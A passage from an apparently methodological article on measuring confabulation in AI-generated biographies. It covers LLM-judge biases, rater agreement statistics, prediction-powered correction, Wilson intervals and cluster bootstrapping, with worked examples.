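Under the standard instructions, 354 of the 359 labels that Luna supplied for texts that didn't mention the labeled fact were true of the celebrity, so a check against an encyclopedia would have found almost nothing wrong. This matters little to a tester who only wants to know whether claims are true, but it is a serious problem in a test of grounding, which measures whether a model kept to its sources. In the StorySage test, a judge with information about Esther Duflo's career from its training could have marked a claim as supported even if the interviews never mentioned it.

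The risk is probably lower for obscure people. Luna added nothing to silent texts about the 14 celebrities it didn't recognise, or to those with synthetic names, although it claimed to recognise 14.5 per cent of the synthetic names. But the task was labelling very short texts, so the rates may not carry over to judging whole biographies.

A sentence reminding the model that the person might only share a celebrity's name worked as well as masking the name. But the reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy about gender when the text did indicate it, from 85.9 to 77.7 per cent, while masking raised it to 100. A tester who masks the name must mask it in both the claim and the record.

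Some judges also disregard a record that contradicts what they have learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the replacements. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, close to chance. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, it fell from 98.0 to 70.9 per cent, or from 97.8 to 87.0 per cent when the replacement was plausible. The judges often rejected answers that matched the replacement.

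GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in the published comparisons, so newer judges may largely avoid this problem. With an older judge, a tester should be careful wherever the record corrects a common error. A judge that had learned the misprinted date of 2001 for Marit Ekeland's practice might mark the correct answer, 2011, as wrong.

### Checking the judge against people

Agreement between two judge models is weak evidence that either is right. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 answers, but both could have made the same mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes two such shared mistakes. Judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers, and judges given only a reference tend to reject correct answers that are missing from it.

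Human labels aren't perfect either. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, agreement among the experts who checked claims was only 0.39 (Krippendorff's alpha). Fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted but the AI judge had rejected. They found that in 60 per cent of these cases the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous.

Česnik and colleagues measured agreement on confabulation itself. Three cognitive science students labelled 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to prompts designed to elicit confabulation, and 59 per cent of the responses counted as confabulatory. The researchers report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in the labels that reflects differences between responses rather than between annotators. It was 0.605 for a single student and 0.821 for the average of all three. The higher figure follows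 from the lower one, because averaging cancels some individual errors:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.605}{1 + 2 \times 0.605} = 0.821$$

If a study uses one annotator per response and its task is about as hard as this one, its reliability will probably be closer to 0.6 than to 0.8.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items for deciding whether a judge can replace people. Their test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the others. The judge gets a small allowance because it costs less. If a statistical test shows that the judge beats at least half of the annotators, the tester can justify using it. At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets they tried.

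A hundred labels may be enough for that decision but too few to measure how often a judge misses something rare. If 3 per cent of claims are accusations of a crime, a random sample of 100 will contain about three. The tester should label extra accusations, and keep them apart from the random sample when calculating the overall rate.

### When raters agree and kappa is zero

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, and it is zero when they agree only as often as chance predicts. If there are two labels, and the first rater gives one of them to a share $a$ of the items and the second rater gives it to a share $b$, the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

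In one of the memoir audit's reliability checks, the original rater marked one of 60 scenes as verified and the re-rater marked none. They agreed on 59 scenes, or 98.3 per cent. Chance agreement is also 98.3 per cent:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{60} \times 0 + \frac{59}{60} \times 1 = 0.983$$

Kappa is therefore 0. In the audit's other check, the raters agreed on fewer scenes but had a higher kappa. Both kappa values can be calculated from the counts in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*.

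| | First re-rater | Second re-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes the original rater verified | 3 | 1 |
| Scenes the re-rater verified | 2 | 0 |
| Scenes both verified | 1 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.0% | 98.3% |
| Kappa | 0.375 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.90 | 0.97 |

If each rater had verified one scene, but not the same one, kappa would have been −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports similar values for rare violations, although the same judge model reached 0.85 on a more common type.

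The last row of the table is an alternative that *RupeeBias* (2026) uses for lopsided labels. If $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $k$ the number of possible labels, it is

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{k\,p_o - 1}{k - 1}$$

This measure depends only on raw agreement and the number of labels, so it doesn't collapse when one label dominates. But it can make a check look better than it is. A rater who marked all 60 scenes as unverified without reading them would have scored the same 0.97 as the second re-rater. Kappa's value of zero is misleading as a summary of overall agreement, but it correctly reflects the lack of evidence in this sample that the raters can agree on which scenes are real.

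The table of counts is the most informative thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it. The tester can also report agreement on the rare label alone. This is twice the number of scenes both raters verified, divided by the sum of the two raters' verified totals. It is 40 per cent for the first re-rater (2 out of 5) and zero for the second.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

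If a judge makes systematic mistakes, grading more claims with it only gives a more precise wrong answer. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and removes that error from the judge's rate on a larger set. If $X$ is a human label and $J$ the judge's label, each 1 for a confabulation and 0 for anything else, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (X_j - J_j)$$

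The left-hand sum covers $N$ claims that only the judge has labelled. The right-hand sum covers $n$ claims with both kinds of label.

Suppose a tester has 1,100 claims from biographies of dentists and picks 100 at random for people to label. On the other 1,000, the judge marks 310 as confabulations, or 31 per cent. On the 100, the judge marks 28 and the people mark 22, because they reject seven of the claims it marked and add one it missed. The judge's rate on the 100 is therefore 6 points too high, and subtracting this from 31 gives a corrected rate of 25 per cent.

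| Method | Confabulation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 claims | 31% | 28–34% |
| People alone, 100 claims | 22% | 14–30% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 25% | 19–31% |
| The same with the judge's labels weighted by 0.67 | 24% | 19–29% |

The intervals assume that the claims are independent. The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on a biased estimate. Without the judge, people would have to label about 175 claims to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

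The bottom row uses a refinement that multiplies every judge label by a weight, $\lambda$, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human labels, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge with its *sensitivity*, the share of true positives it finds, and its *specificity*, the share of negatives it clears. In the example these are 21 of 22 and 71 of 78. The usual correction then gives

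$$\frac{0.31 + \tfrac{71}{78} - 1}{\tfrac{21}{22} + \tfrac{71}{78} - 1} \approx 0.255$$

This is close to the other corrected rates. Its advantage is that the human-labelled set can contain extra confabulations, as long as the judge detects them about as easily as the rest.

Neither correction carries over safely from one tested model to another. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic factuality metrics misjudge different systems in different ways, so a tester who compares two models needs human labels for both.

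### The test on biographies of computer scientists

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the method to several judges with different costs. In a test on 524 biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it estimates the share of recorded facts that are consistent with the biographies. For example, one recorded fact is that the mathematician Richard Hamming joined Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1946. His biography gives 1945, so the pair counts as inconsistent.

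The cheap judges were groups of one or more copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model. Each copy gave its reasoning on a pair, and another copy read the answers and decided. If that copy was uncertain, the group could debate a second time, and a coin toss settled any pair still undecided after that.

The researchers drew 250 pairs with reference labels, estimated the overall rate with each method, and repeated this 500,000 times. For every number of labels they tried, the new method had a smaller average error than using the reference labels alone or earlier forms of prediction-powered inference. With the largest numbers of labels, its 95 per cent intervals contained the overall rate about 94 per cent of the time. With ten labels, every method's intervals missed it much more often.

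However, the reference labels are majority votes from five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the biographies, and no person labelled them for the test. The researchers defend this by citing an earlier study in which a model agreed with people on more than 95 per cent of 100 samples, but that model was ChatGPT. The experiment therefore shows that cheap judges can help recover an expensive judge's verdicts, but not how accurate those verdicts are.

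Even a strong judge's estimates may need correction. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the share of correct solutions in a set of mathematical proofs. Its estimate became more biased when the model reasoned for longer, and prediction-powered inference removed the bias.

### An interval for a single rate

The Wilson interval gives a range for a proportion. For $x$ cases out of $n$, with $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, it is

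$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

In the memoir audit, 354 of 366 scenes failed verification, so $\hat p$ is 0.9672. The numerator is 0.9725 ± 0.0190 and the denominator is 1.0105, which gives an interval from 94.4 to 98.1 per cent.

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 94.9 to 98.5 per cent here, so the choice of formula hardly affects this result. It matters much more when every case has the same outcome. All 60 of GPT-5.4's ungrounded memoir entries failed verification. The textbook formula would give an interval of 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that no further entry could pass, while Wilson's gives 94.0 to 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook approach for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

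Wilson's formula accounts only for chance variation between independent cases, not for a judge's mistakes. The audit's 366 scenes all concern one woman, so the interval doesn't measure how the rate would vary between people.

### Resampling people instead of claims

Claims from one biography tend to be right or wrong together. A model may have a lot of information about one dentist and none about another, and a false claim invented early in a biography can lead to more.

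Suppose a model writes 25 claims about each of 40 people, and invents everything about eight of them and nothing about the rest. The confabulation rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 per cent. Because the claims about each person are either all invented or all not, the test contains only 40 independent results, and the Wilson interval for 8 out of 40 is 10.5 to 34.8 per cent. Treating all 1,000 claims as independent would give an interval of 17.6 to 22.6 per cent, which is too narrow.

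Real biographies are less extreme. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of claims per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims about the same person. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and each person has 25 claims, the design effect is 5.8. The 1,000 claims then carry about as much information as 172 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.4 times as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for grouped questions made the margin of error up to three times as wide on real tests.

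A tester doesn't need to know $\rho$ to calculate an interval. The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by resampling:

1. Draw 40 people at random from the 40 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the claims about each person drawn, counting them again each time that person appears, and calculate the rate.
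3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 rates and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. The remaining range is the 95 per cent interval.

*When the Text Is Silent* resamples in this way, keeping each celebrity together with the matching control names. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, automates the procedure. To compare two models on the same people, the tester should use the same draw for both, so that each hard case has equal weight for both models. If people have corrected the judge, each repetition should also include the correction.

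The method needs enough people to draw from. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the related formulas that adjust standard errors, because with fewer groups the margin tends to be too small. With a fixed budget, a tester will usually learn more about a model's general rate from ten claims about each of 100 people than from 100 claims about each of ten people.

### What to report with a rate

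Readers can't interpret a confabulation rate without knowing how the tester obtained it. The record that claims are checked against can by itself change which model looks best. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against Wikipedia, they found support for only about two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. On the recheck, one training method went from scoring below the untrained model to scoring significantly above it.

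A report should therefore state at least the following. The example is invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| People | 66 little-documented Norwegian dentists, all of whom consented |
| Record | licence and business registers and the dentists' own testimony, collected in September 2026 |
| Prompt | the full wording, the model version and the temperature, with a new conversation for each person |
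| Refusal | the prompt allowed "I don't know", and the model declined for 6 of the 66 |
| Web search | off |
| Denominator | all 1,500 claims in the 60 biographies, including 210 that the record could neither confirm nor contradict |
| Judge | the model and its instructions, with names masked; three people labelled 150 random claims, and the full table of agreement is public |
| Interval | 25% of claims after correcting the judge, with a 95% interval of 17% to 34% from 2,000 resamples by person |
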